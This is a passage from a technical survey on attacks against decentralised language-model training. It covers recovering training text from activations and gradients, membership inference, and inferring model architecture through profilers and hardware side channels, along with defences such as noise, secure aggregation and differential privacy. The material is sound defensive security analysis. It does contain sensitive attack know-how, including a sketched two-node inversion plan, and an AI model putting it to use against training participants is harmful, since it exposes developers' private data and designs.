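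All of these attacks except Dong and colleagues' last one need the weights of the earlier layers or of a close relative. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, did without both. They noticed that the activation at position i depends mostly on the token at that position:

eᵢ = g(tᵢ) + ε(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here g(tᵢ) is the contribution of the current token, and ε is a much smaller shift caused by the tokens before it. Activations for the same token therefore form a cluster, and a simple classifier can learn to match clusters to tokens. Because it classifies each position separately, a mistake at one position doesn't affect the others. The attacker gets training examples by sending its own text through the system, and about 200 examples of each token were enough.

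Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested a similar classifier with only about 880 training examples.

| Attack | What the attacker must have | Recovered in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, by optimisation | Weights of all earlier layers | A 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle of Llama 3 8B, with a token-match score of 87 out of 100 |
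| Dong and colleagues, by trained inverter | Its own texts, similar to the hidden ones, and their activations | Prompts of about 1,000 tokens, with a score of 82 |
| Fan and colleagues | Weights of all earlier layers | Over 99% of tokens after five layers of Qwen3-8B |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Weights of the whole model | 97.5% of 10-token texts without an error |
| Luo and colleagues, unlimited queries | The ability to send its own text through the system | Over 90% of tokens in most settings |
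| Luo and colleagues, few queries | The same, with as little as one example of each token | Over 50% in early layers, much less in late ones |
| Cunningham | About 880 pairs of tokens and activations | 59% of tokens after two layers, 35% after eight |

The figures for attackers without weights are less certain than the others. When Fan and colleagues ran Luo and colleagues' classifier on Qwen3-8B, it recovered only 43 per cent of tokens. The two groups used different models and texts, and Luo and colleagues had found that the choice of training text matters. Their classifier for GPT-2, trained on Wikipedia, recovered 98 per cent of tokens from other Wikipedia text but 61 per cent from a set of questions and answers, because about a quarter of the tokens in that set were missing from its training data. Adding random sequences containing the missing tokens brought accuracy back above 90 per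 cent in most cases.

### When the earlier layers are secret

A developer who fine-tunes a public model or continues its pretraining is vulnerable to the published Activation Inversion Attack. Longer training would move the activations further from those of the public model, and Dai and colleagues did not measure how far they can move before the attack fails.

None of these experiments tested an attack on a model during pretraining from scratch, when the attacker has no public copy of the earlier layers. Another model with the same architecture is unlikely to help, because models trained from different random starting points develop different internal representations. Dong and colleagues found the activations of separately trained model families so distinct that a program could use them to tell which family a target came from. Luo and colleagues sent their own text through the pipeline, but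 an attacker can't do this during pretraining because the coordinator chooses the batches.

The attacker needs pairs of known text and activations. Most pretraining datasets contain public text such as Wikipedia, so the attacker probably already has some of the training text. The difficulty is working out which arriving activations belong to it.

An attacker could collect tokens with known activations by running one node at the first stage and another in the middle. If each node handles 5 per cent of the batches and the system routes them independently, both nodes receive the same batch 0.25 per cent of the time. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, that gives 2.5 billion tokens with known activations. Two hundred examples of each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary come to only about 26 million, although collecting enough examples of rare tokens would take much more ordinary text. The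 attacker would still have to match the records from the two nodes, for example by arrival time. It could then use the inverter on the other 95 per cent of the batches that pass through its middle node. The coordinator can prevent this by running the first stage on its own machines.

An attacker might also use the clusters' statistics to identify which token each one represents. If activations group by token, the clusters amount to a substitution cipher, which the attacker could try to break in the same way as the private vocabulary discussed earlier. This would require neither the weights nor a node at the first stage. Luo and colleagues did not try this attack, which is a conjecture based on the clustering they observed in finished models. Clusters also overlap more in deeper layers, which would make them harder to separate.

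With either method, the inverter would go out of date as training changed the weights, so the attacker would have to keep collecting new pairs. How quickly this happens is unknown, but it is probably fastest early in training, when the weights change most, and slowest in the annealing phase, when the learning rate falls. The high-quality data that developers save for the end would then be the easiest to recover.

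### Rotating transforms and compressed activations

The transforms in *Unextractable Protocol Models* don't hide text from the next node in the pipeline, because that node receives each random matrix T. If that node's owner keeps every T, they can use the inverse matrices to convert all the recorded activations back to one coordinate system. The transforms would only hinder someone who has activations from different times but lacks the matrices that connect them.

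Compression does remove information, so the question is how much remains. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a 2026 run by the company Macrocosmos that trained a 100-billion-weight model in 16 stages, on single GPUs spread across five data centres. A learned compressor at each boundary reduced the activations 64-fold, from 140.6 megabytes per transfer to 2.2. The model follows the Llama design and has 90 blocks of layers, which implies activations of roughly 9,000 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, this gives

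9,000 × 16 = 144,000 bits per token before compression

144,000 ÷ 64 = 2,250 bits per token after compression

The result is about 130 times the 17 bits needed to identify a token. The activation would have to be compressed more than 8,000-fold before it became too small to identify its token.

This calculation shows that the token's identity would fit in the compressed activations, but not that the compressor keeps it. In principle, a compressor could treat two near-synonyms as the same word. It can't discard much, though, because the later stages must predict the next token from the compressed activations alone, and predicting names, numbers or code often depends on the exact preceding tokens. Cruz calls the method lossless. An attacker at the receiving stage also has the layers that expand the activations.

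No inversion experiment covered here used activations from a learned compressor. In the closest test, Fan and colleagues set the smallest activations to zero. With half of them zeroed, their attack still recovered 97 per cent of tokens on Qwen3-8B. With 90 per cent zeroed on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it recovered only about a quarter of the tokens on general questions. But these models had not been trained to work with zeroed activations, and in the example Fan and colleagues print, the model's own answer no longer made sense with 90 per cent zeroed.

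An attacker may also want a particular fact rather than the full text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a test on a Granite model that keeps a running summary of the conversation, called a recurrent state. An attacker who saw 8,192 randomly chosen numbers, 0.149 per cent of the state, identified a person's private condition 69 per cent of the time in one run and 83 per cent in another, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This shows that a small part of a model's internal state can reveal what a text is about. It is weak evidence about text recovery, because picking one answer from a short list takes far less information than rebuilding a text.

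### Adding noise

Nikolaou and colleagues calculated how much noise SipIt can tolerate. At each position, they take the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would produce. If the noise is less than half that distance, the true token is still the closest match and SipIt recovers it. Noise can therefore reliably stop the attack only if it blurs the differences between neighbouring tokens, which the model also relies on.

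With random noise of variance 0.1, Fan and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-0.6B still recovered 87 per cent of the tokens in general questions. At variance 1, recovery dropped to 3 per cent, but the model's answers became useless. On Falcon3-1B, the attack still recovered 68 per cent at variance 1. Dong and colleagues tested rounding, dropout, noisy input vectors and a formal privacy method that adds calibrated noise. None stopped their trained inverter without badly damaging the model's output.

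Random noise is inefficient because much of it changes the activations in directions that don't affect the reconstruction. Fan and colleagues' defence, PriPert, searches for a perturbation that disrupts the reconstruction as much as possible while changing the model's output as little as possible. In one of their examples, the attack recovered mostly unrelated words from a question about why people enjoy horror films, while the model still gave a sensible answer. Finding the perturbation takes extra computation for every input, and an attacker with enough pairs of text and perturbed activations could train a new inverter on them.

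These studies measured how noise affects a finished model's answers. During training, the noise would enter every step and also distort the gradients. The studies did not test how much that would slow learning or lower the model's final quality.

### Shuffling the activations

Some systems for private inference shuffle the numbers in each activation before another party sees them. *PermLLM* (2024) combines random shuffling with cryptography and was tested on a model with about 6 billion weights. According to its subtitle, it achieves private inference "within 3 Seconds under WAN", meaning over a long-distance network connection. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) reports that the designers of such systems justified their security by the number of possible orders. There are about 10¹³⁰²⁰ possible orders for 4,096 numbers.

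An attacker can identify tokens from shuffled activations without recovering the original order, because shuffling a list doesn't change the numbers in it. The attacker computes the activation for each candidate token and compares the two lists in a way that ignores order, for example by sorting both. *Hidden No More*, the published version of that work by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, reports almost perfect recovery from several models with public weights, including against some defences that use shuffling or noise. Ritual's *Cascade*, an article about the same research, says the attack broke PermLLM, STIP and Centaur. The basic version requires the model's weights, but Ritual's *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* mentions extensions to the closed-weight settings of STIP and Centaur.

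Thomas and colleagues propose a defence, also called Cascade, that divides the token positions among several parties so that none receives a complete sequence. Their attack recovers tokens in order, so every gap multiplies the number of guesses it needs. With Llama 3's vocabulary, two missing tokens allow 16 billion combinations and three allow about 2 × 10¹⁵. They report that Cascade withstood their own attack and earlier ones, with much less overhead than full cryptographic protection. However, it gives no cryptographic guarantee and was designed for answering queries, not for training. Using it in pipeline training would require dividing every stage among several owners, who would have to exchange data within each layer because attention combines information from different positions. The owners would also have to be independent, since a Sybil attacker could pose as several of them and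 collect their pieces.

### Keeping more layers on the coordinator's machines

A coordinator can run more of the first layers itself, so contributors see only activations from deeper in the model. This makes most attacks less accurate. When half the activations were set to zero, Fan and colleagues recovered 99 per cent of tokens in general questions after two layers of Qwen3-0.6B and 70 per cent after seven.

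Taking activations from a deeper layer gives little protection against an attacker who knows the weights. SipIt took only slightly longer on GPT-2's last layer than on its first, and Słowikowski and Majewski's 97.5 per cent result came from the last layer.

It may help more when the earlier layers are secret. In Cunningham's test, recovery fell from 59 to 35 per cent as private layers rose from two to eight. The test used only 221 examples, and results varied by about 10 points between runs. Cunningham calls the attack a lower bound, because the classifier ignored neighbouring words and had little training data.

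Each extra private layer added about 3 milliseconds per token, which is small compared with the network delay when a model answers a query. During training, however, the coordinator has to process the entire dataset through every layer it keeps. Cunningham's model has 32 layers, and those near the output need the same protection as those near the input. Keeping eight layers private at each end would leave the coordinator doing half of the training itself.

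## Recovering training text from shared gradients and weight updates

Nodes that train on different shards still exchange numbers computed from those shards. In the Covenant-72B run, each peer uploaded its pseudo-gradient to a storage bucket whose location every participant could see, and all peers downloaded the updates that the validator selected. Each peer therefore received about 16 updates from other peers per round, each in a separate file. INTELLECT-1's nodes averaged their pseudo-gradients, so each node knew only its own contribution and the average.

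Most research on what gradients and weight updates reveal comes from federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a shared model on private data and send only these updates to a server. These studies usually treat the server as the attacker, because it sees each update separately. In the Covenant-72B training run, every peer could also see each update separately.

### How a gradient exposes its inputs

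A linear layer multiplies each token's input vector x by a weight matrix W to get an output y = xW. Let q be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The gradient for W is then the outer product of x and q, a table whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢ·qⱼ. For example, if x = (2, 1, 3) and q = (0.5, −1), the gradient is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Row 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
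| Row 3 | 1.5 | −3 |

Both columns have the proportions 2:1:3, so anyone who sees the gradient knows x up to a scaling factor. If this is the model's first layer, x comes from the table of token vectors, and the attacker can look up which token it belongs to. In deeper layers, x is an activation, which the attacker still has to turn into text by activation inversion.

For a batch of b tokens, the gradient is a sum of such tables:

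∂L/∂W = x₁ᵀq₁ + x₂ᵀq₂ + … + x_bᵀq_b

Each column is now a mixture of the b input vectors, so the columns all lie in a subspace with at most b dimensions. Each input vector has d numbers, where d is the model's width. While b is smaller than d, nearly all vectors fall outside the subspace, so an attacker can test a candidate token by checking whether its vector falls inside. Once b reaches d, the columns can span the whole space and every candidate passes.

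The non-zero rows in the gradient of the input token vector table show which tokens were in the batch, but not their order. A token that isn't in the batch has no effect on the loss through its input vector, so its row is zero.

Many models, including Covenant-72B, use the same embedding table for input and output, which is called tying the embeddings. The output layer gives every vocabulary entry some probability at every position, so every row of a tied table gets a non-zero gradient, whether or not its token was in the input. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) instead take the rows with the largest gradients and solve for the tokens that must have appeared as inputs. They expect this to find most of the real tokens, along with some false ones.

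### From gradient matching to exact recovery

Deep Leakage from Gradients (2019) introduced the general method, gradient inversion. The attacker starts with random input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the input until that gradient matches the observed one. This works well for images, whose pixels can change by small amounts, but words are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually. LAMP (2022) therefore alternated gradient matching with a search over real words, and used a language model to favour fluent sentences. On GPT-2, it recovered 73 per cent of the words when the gradient came from one short sentence, but only 9 per cent when it came from eight.

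*DAGER* (2024) replaced gradient matching with the subspace test. It tests every vocabulary entry against the gradient of the first attention layer, which leaves a short list of tokens. It then builds sentences one token at a time, testing each extension against the gradient of the second layer. Like SipIt, it relies on each position depending only on the tokens up to that point.

DAGER's results on film-review sentences reflect the limit at b = d, with wider models leaking more text per update. On GPT-2, whose width is 768, DAGER recovered 98 per cent of the words from a batch of 32 sentences but 3 per cent from a batch of 64. On Llama 2 7B, whose width is 4,096, it recovered over 99 per cent from a batch of 128, though each batch took more than two hours.

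### Attacks published in 2026

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, computes the gradient each would produce, and picks the small set whose gradients best add up to the observed one. This helps most with long texts. Li and Li report recovering meaningful text from a batch of 128 film reviews, the largest they tried.

Gradients in real training are often rounded to 16 bits, which can make DAGER's pass-or-fail test unreliable. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that instead adjusts each token vector until it lies as close as possible to the subspaces of 15 layers. Rounding gradients to BF16, a 16-bit format, reduced this attack's recovery on Gemma-3-4B from 99 to 94.5 per cent, while DAGER's fell to zero. In its original tests, however, DAGER recovered over 99 per cent of the words from two Llama 3 models at 16-bit precision. *TIGER*'s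 tests were small, with at most 128 tokens per gradient for Gemma-3-4B.

Shrikanth and colleagues put the attacker in a contributor's position. One of c participants receives the average gradient G, subtracts its own gradient G_own, and obtains the average of the others:

(c·G − G_own) / (c − 1)

The attack lists the tokens used in the training text and assembles them into candidate sentences. To choose each next word, it combines a language model's predictions with evidence from the output layer's gradient. For each token, that gradient contains the hidden states that preceded the token in the training text. The attack then computes the gradients that each candidate sentence would have produced, and accepts the candidate only if those gradients appear in the average at a consistent scale. It subtracts the accepted sentences' gradients from the average, which makes the remaining sentences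 easier to separate, and repeats the process.

This is the first of these attacks to recover exact sentences well past the limit. With up to four times as many tokens as the model's width, it recovered as many as 80.2 per cent of the sentences word for word, and every sentence it accepted was correct. Earlier attacks recovered none exactly under the same conditions.

| Attack | Model | Text behind one gradient | Recovered |
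|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | Llama 2 7B | 128 short sentences | 98 to 99.7% of words |
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 8 film reviews of up to 512 tokens | 88% of words (DAGER: 69%) |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 8 passages of 16 tokens | 92% of tokens |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Models that run attention and feed-forward layers side by side | Up to 4 tokens per unit of width | Up to 80.2% of sentences, exactly |

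Li and Li give a score of 76 per cent for 16 reviews. They label it ROUGE-L, but their full results list the matching scores for smaller batches as ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words.

### How far a Covenant-72B update is from these tests

A Covenant-72B update covers 11.8 million tokens, and the model's width is 8,192, so each update covers 1,440 tokens per unit of width. This is 360 times the highest ratio that Shrikanth and colleagues report. Even one of the 30 steps in an update uses 393,216 tokens, or 48 per unit of width. Li and Li's largest batch contained at most 65,536 tokens, so a Covenant-72B update covers at least 180 times as much text.

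The optimiser probably affects recovery more than the amount of text does. All the attacks above rely on the update being a sum of outer products. AdamW divides each weight's averaged gradient by the square root of that weight's running average of squared gradients. Because the divisor differs from weight to weight, the result is no longer a sum of outer products, and its columns need not lie in the subspace of the inputs. The running averages also include gradients from earlier batches.

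Taking several steps between exchanges is not enough by itself to protect the training text. In a test on GPT-2, DAGER recovered 95 per cent of the words after 40 steps, made up of ten passes over 16 sentences in batches of four. But those steps reused the same 16 sentences, and the learning rate was so low that the weights barely moved. With a learning rate five times as high, recovery fell to 84 per cent. A Covenant-72B peer, by contrast, uses new text at every step, and an outsider doesn't know the weights between exchanges.

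#### What the compression removes

Lidin and colleagues divide each weight matrix into blocks of 64 by 64. From the 4,096 values in a block, a peer sends only the 64 largest, at 2 bits each, plus 12 bits to give each one's position:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits per block, compared with 131,072 at full precision

For 72 billion weights this comes to about 2 gigabytes. Nineteen bits are enough to identify a token in Covenant-72B's vocabulary, so the 11.8 million tokens behind the update take up 28 megabytes. The compressed update is about 70 times that size, so its size alone doesn't rule out recovering the text.

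Evidence from other models is mixed. Biswas, Even and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Noise*, reconstructed recognisable photographs from the largest eighth of the values in an update. When the sender chose an eighth of the values at random, the reconstructed images were too blurred to make out. So top-k selection, which sends only the largest values, keeps many of the values an attacker needs. Peers training Covenant-72B send only one value in 64, but each adds its unsent values to its next update, with a decay factor of 0.95. Someone who saves the updates from every round therefore eventually receives more information than a single file contains.

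No attack described here comes close to recovering text from an update like this. This doesn't prove such updates are safe, since Shrikanth and colleagues exceeded a limit that had held for two years. But a Covenant-72B peer who wanted the text would have found it easier to collect shards than to invert updates.

### What an update can still reveal

#### Whether a document was in the data

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data. It needs far less information than reconstruction, because the attacker already has the text and wants only a yes or no. The answer could still matter to a developer who doesn't want outsiders to know that a certain book or benchmark was in the data.

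Attacks that try to tell whether a given text was in the training data work poorly on finished language models. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large evaluation in which these attacks mostly did only slightly better than guessing on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. Stronger attacks exist, but they usually require training many reference models for comparison (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025).

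An attacker has a better chance of detecting a training text from an update than from the finished model, because the update depends mostly on recent text. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a text was in the batch by running it through the model and measuring how far its activations lie from the subspace of the gradient. The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a text from the batch above one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. On Qwen2.5-14B, the AUC was 1.0 for batches of up to 64 short reviews. For batches of 1,024 reviews, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, depending on which part of the model was being trained.

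The figures for large batches may be unreliable. In all five rows of the results table, the entries for batches of 384 and 640 are identical, as are those for 512 and 786, which looks like a copying error. The attack was weaker on longer texts, with an AUC of 0.73 on Llama 3 8B for 16 full-length film reviews.

Using the much smaller BERT-Base, Deng and colleagues also tested updates that kept only the largest 1 per cent of values, close to Covenant-72B's 1.6 per cent. The AUC was 0.73 for a single sentence and 0.54 for 16, which is barely better than guessing. A Covenant-72B update covers much more text, with 5,760 sequences of 2,048 tokens each.

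Another membership test, which needs no subspace, is the loss comparison that Covenant-72B's validator ran on these compressed updates to check that peers had trained on their assigned text. Any peer held the weights and the updates, so it could have run the same comparison on a document of its choice, using the other peers' updates from that round as controls. But the validator had an easier task because it could combine results from many texts and rounds. A document that fills one sequence makes up 1/5,760 of an update, so its effect may be too small to distinguish from the model's general improvement.

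#### Topics and languages

The loss comparison should work better for whole categories of text, because the attacker can average over thousands of samples. Biswas and colleagues describe a linkability attack, in which the attacker measures the loss of each received model on several known datasets and attributes the model to the dataset with the lowest loss. A Covenant-72B peer could similarly test each update on collections of legal text, Python code or Korean news to see where it lowers the loss most.

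If the coordinator put a single source or language in each shard, the differences between peers' updates should show which one each peer received. If it shuffled everything together, the updates will all look alike, and comparing them will reveal only what the training data is like as a whole.

#### Rare tokens

An update of 11.8 million tokens contains each of Covenant-72B's 262,208 vocabulary entries 45 times on average. Common words will be in every update, so only rare entries, such as characters from an unusual script or fragments of technical notation, are informative.

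Tying and AdamW both make this signal less clear, because every row of the table moves a little and AdamW enlarges small but steady gradients. An unused row may therefore move almost as far as a used one. The compressed update may still show which tokens were used. Each block covers 64 vocabulary entries and 64 of the 8,192 numbers in their vectors, and the peer sends 64 values from each block, so the update contains an average of 128 values per entry. An entry with many more values than its neighbours has probably moved in an unusual way, perhaps because its token occurred in the text. This follows from the published format, but the studies above did not test it.

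### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets nodes compute the sum of their updates without showing the individual ones. Each pair of nodes agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A, B and C hold the values 5, 2 and 4, and the secret numbers are 70 for A and B, 31 for A and C, and 12 for B and C:

| Node | Calculation | Sent |
|---|---|---|
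| A | 5 + 70 + 31 | 106 |
| B | 2 − 70 + 12 | −56 |
| C | 4 − 31 − 12 | −39 |

The three numbers the nodes send add up to 11, the same as 5 + 2 + 4, but none of them reveals its sender's original value. If a node drops out halfway, its random numbers no longer cancel, so a run that lets nodes join and leave needs a way to correct the sum.

Biswas and colleagues list high complexity and communication overhead as the drawbacks of the method, and Deng and colleagues left it out of their tests for the same reason. For Covenant-72B, the main drawback would be losing most of the compression. Peers choose different positions to send, so the random numbers have to cover every weight. If each of 17 peers contributes a 2-bit value or a zero at each weight, the sum has up to 69 possible values and needs 7 bits. Each peer would then upload 63 gigabytes instead of 2. At 500 megabits per second, this would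 take about 17 minutes, while a whole round of the run lasted about 21.

The peers could avoid this by all sending the same randomly chosen positions. Biswas and colleagues found that random selection also hid the photographs better in their test, but they note that it slows training and lowers final accuracy.

Secure aggregation is also hard to combine with open participation, because the validator has to test each update separately. Lidin and colleagues also scale each update relative to the median size, so that no peer can dominate the average. Neither step works on masked updates, which look like random noise, so a peer could send rubbish or copy someone else's work and still be paid.

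The peers could unmask their updates for the validator alone, but then the validator, which may be an outsider, could study them. They could also form small groups and let the validator score the sum of each group's updates. This would hide individual updates, but honest peers would share the blame for a dishonest peer in their group.

The sum of the updates can also leak information. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues works on an average. A Sybil attacker who controls every peer but one can also subtract its own updates from the sum to get the remaining peer's. If nodes add up updates in overlapping groups, the differences between the sums may isolate one node's update. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) describes a reconstruction attack on secure aggregation in networks without a central server. In one example, the attack recovered the message "Where are all the banana slugs?" exactly,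 but a longer message came out as a few loosely related words.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect what an observer sees. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the observer sees almost the same thing whether or not the example was included. The usual method scales down each example's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

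Deng and colleagues measured how much the noise reduced the model's accuracy. Without noise, BERT-Base reached 91 per cent accuracy on a grammar task. At a noise level of 0.01, accuracy fell to 84 per cent, and the membership attack still had an AUC of 0.86 for batches of 16. At 0.1, the noise stopped the attack, reducing the AUC to 0.52, but it also ruined the model, reducing accuracy to 51 per cent.

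Kalikman and colleagues found a more favourable trade-off when using noise to defend against reconstruction. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on a question-answering task hardly changed until the noise level passed 0.01. A tenth of that noise cut TIGER's recovery from 92 to 19 per cent for eight passages, although TIGER still recovered 71 per cent of a single passage. The two studies' noise levels are not directly comparable, because the effect of noise depends on the size of a model's gradients. Kalikman and colleagues did not limit the size of each example's gradient before adding noise, so their result carries no formal privacy guarantee.

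Biswas and colleagues tested noise on image models that nodes trained without a server. Low noise barely reduced membership inference, medium noise made training break down after about 45 rounds, and high noise kept the model from learning at all. These are all small models or fine-tuning tasks, and the harm to training could be quite different when pretraining a model the size of Covenant-72B.

In open runs, peers would have to add the noise themselves, and they would also have an incentive to leave it out. A noisier update lowers the loss less, so a peer that added the noise would score lower than one that didn't.

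Even if every peer complied, the differential privacy guarantee would cover only single examples. Differential privacy is designed to preserve patterns that many examples share, because training depends on learning them. It could hide whether a certain article was in the data, but an observer could still find out that a large part of the data was Python code.

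## Working out the architecture and optimiser settings

Every machine that runs a layer holds an exact description of that layer, because multiplying two matrices requires their sizes. Training on text doesn't require the meaning of the tokens. The machine's owner can look for the layer's description in the client software, the GPU's memory, a record of the GPU's operations, or the hardware's power and radio signals.

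### Reading the client's files

Training clients are usually Python programs, which arrive as readable text, and the model's dimensions tend to sit in a small configuration file next to the code. Hugging Face's *Covenant-72B / config.json*, which accompanies the finished model, describes the whole design in 673 bytes. Its main entries are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 80 |
| Width (numbers per activation vector) | 8,192 |
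| Query heads | 64 |
| Key-value heads | 8 |
| Numbers per head | 128 |
| Feed-forward width | 28,672 |
| Vocabulary | 262,144 |

Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. In the attention block, each query head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions, and uses the result to mix those positions' value vectors. In this model, eight query heads share each set of keys and values, which saves memory. The feed-forward block expands each vector from 8,192 numbers to 28,672, then shrinks it back.

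The code also contains choices that the model's dimensions don't show. For example, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* lists a "max-z-loss", an extra term in the loss that keeps training stable. Contributors could find this term by reading the program that computes the loss, but not by measuring the model's matrices.

Both developers published these details anyway, but a developer with a private design would have to send the same information to any node that holds the full model. A pipeline worker needs only the entries for its own layers, but it may receive the rest if the coordinator sends every node the same package, as Avraham and colleagues did.

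### Inspecting memory and GPU operations

Even if the developer compiles the client so that contributors can't read the source, the weights have to be in GPU memory while the program runs. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that common frameworks store weights in large unbroken regions and read them in a predictable order. Someone with a raw copy of the memory can therefore work out where each layer begins and what shape its matrices have, without using the framework.

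CloakLM shuffles the layers and scatters their pages across memory to prevent this. It protects a model that answers queries on rented hardware, and assumes that the attacker can't control the operating system or read the table that links the scattered pages. A contributor controls the operating system, so this defence would not stop them. Jain and colleagues also leave defences during training to future work.

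A profiler is easier to use than a memory dump. It records the operations a GPU performs, and programmers routinely use it to find slow code. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a tool for making models faster that runs PyTorch's standard profiler with shape recording turned on, then uses each GPU operation's name to assign it to one of nine types. A contributor who ran the profiler this way on a PyTorch client would get a list of the matrix multiplications and their dimensions.

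If the client is a closed executable, the contributor can use NVIDIA's profiling tools. Anwar, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *InferNet*, tested this with an attack they originally called EZClone and have since extended. They ran 90 known image and language models and recorded how often each GPU operation ran and how long it took, but not the order. They trained simple classifiers to recognise a model from its profile. The best classifier was right every time when the attacker's GPU matched the target's, and three measurements were enough. It was also right every time on target models pruned to half their capacity.

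Accuracy fell to at most 75 per cent when the attacker had trained the classifier on a different GPU. Moving between the two main frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, lowered it to at most 64 per cent, because they use largely different GPU operations. These limits would matter little to a contributor, who can collect training examples for the classifier on the same machine that runs the client.

A bigger limit is that the attack picks the most likely design from a list. It would identify a standard Llama model but could only match a new private design to the most similar one on the list. The contributor would then have to work out the dimensions from the individual operations. Anwar and colleagues recommend restricting profilers to administrators, which doesn't help when the attacker administers the machine.

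### Measuring the hardware from outside

When the developer runs the client in a trusted execution environment, the computer's owner can't inspect it directly, so measurements from outside the program become useful. The early work behind DeepSniffer, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), recorded memory addresses and traffic on the PCIe bus, which connects a GPU to the rest of the computer. It then used methods from speech recognition to convert the recording into a sequence of layers. *Hermes Attack* (2020) reconstructed models from PCIe traffic alone. According to Jain and colleagues, current Nvidia trusted execution environments encrypt that traffic.

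Encryption can leave the pattern of memory access visible. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack that recovered the structure of image models from custom chips whose memory contents were fully encrypted. One layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it, so a read from recently written addresses suggests a boundary between layers. The number of addresses indicates the size of the output.

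Power use also depends on the model's structure. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) read an Nvidia A40's power and temperature sensors seven times a second for two minutes and trained a classifier on the readings. The attacker was another customer using a separate partition of the same GPU. NVIDIA responded that operators should disable these readings for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. Disabling them would stop the other customer, but the GPU's owner can still attach a power meter.

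*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses an antenna to pick up radio signals from a GPU. Memory activity changes the strength of these signals, and different layers use memory differently. Unlike most of these attacks, this one reconstructs models it has not seen before, provided their layer types and dimensions occurred in its training examples. Motta (2026) instead ran a second program on the target's GPU and measured how much the model slowed that program down.

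| Attack | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues, power and temperature | A40 | Correct language model family 89% of the time; number of heads 100%; number of layers 96 to 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues, radio signals | Five consumer GPUs | 97.6% of the signal assigned to the correct layer type; 94.0% of dimensions and similar settings correct |
| Motta, competition for the GPU | RTX 3050, 4070 and 5070 | F1 score above 0.90 for the type of model; 0.63 to 0.96 for the exact model |

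The F1 score accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Chaudhuri and colleagues' figures for heads and layers come from nine small transformers they built themselves, so the classifier only had to choose among a few combinations.

Xiao and colleagues' attack worked from up to about six metres away. It got 86 per cent of the dimensions right through a concrete wall and 88 per cent without one. But for large language models, they show only that the repeating layers are visible in the signal. *Kraken* (2026) also reports a proof of concept with a language model on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU.

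These tests mostly measured models answering queries. Training also runs each layer backwards, which would change the signals. Anwar and colleagues mention one earlier attack, Leaky DNN, that used the delays when a GPU switched between programs to recover layers and settings during training. A contributor could also train known models on its own machine and use them as examples.

### From one stage to the whole model

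Suppose a developer trained Covenant-72B's design as a pipeline with 16 stages of five layers each. In the real run, every peer held the whole model. The owner of a middle stage would find these matrices in each layer:

| Part | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67,108,864 |
| Key | 8,192 × 1,024 | 8,388,608 |
| Value | 8,192 × 1,024 | 8,388,608 |
| Attention output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67,108,864 |
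| Feed-forward, two expanding matrices | 8,192 × 28,672 each | 469,762,048 |
| Feed-forward, shrinking matrix | 28,672 × 8,192 | 234,881,024 |
| Two normalisation vectors | 8,192 each | 16,384 |
| **Total** | | **855,654,400** |

All the matrices share one dimension, 8,192, which is the model's width. The other dimension of the feed-forward matrices, 28,672, is the feed-forward width. The key matrix is an eighth the size of the query matrix, so there are eight query heads for each key-value head. The owner can't work out the number of heads from the shapes, because 64 heads of size 128 use matrices of the same shape as 128 heads of size 64. The number can be found in the line of code that divides the query vector into heads, or in the attention operation in a profile.

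Multiplying by the number of layers gives

855,654,400 × 5 × 16 = 68,452,352,000

This is 94 per cent of the 72,747,327,488 weights that Lidin and colleagues report. The rest are in two tables, one that converts tokens to vectors at the input and one that converts vectors to token scores at the output, and in a final normalisation vector of 8,192 numbers. Each table has 262,144 × 8,192 = 2,147,483,648 weights.

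| | Total weights |
|---|---|
| Table counted once | 70,599,843,840 |
| Table counted twice | 72,747,327,488 |

Counting the embedding table twice gives exactly the reported parameter count, so the input and output tables must be separate. The text of the Covenant-72B report describes them as tied, but the configuration file has tying switched off. The report also gives the vocabulary size as 262,208, which would make the total too high by 1,048,576 parameters. The configuration file and the Hugging Face model card both give 262,144.

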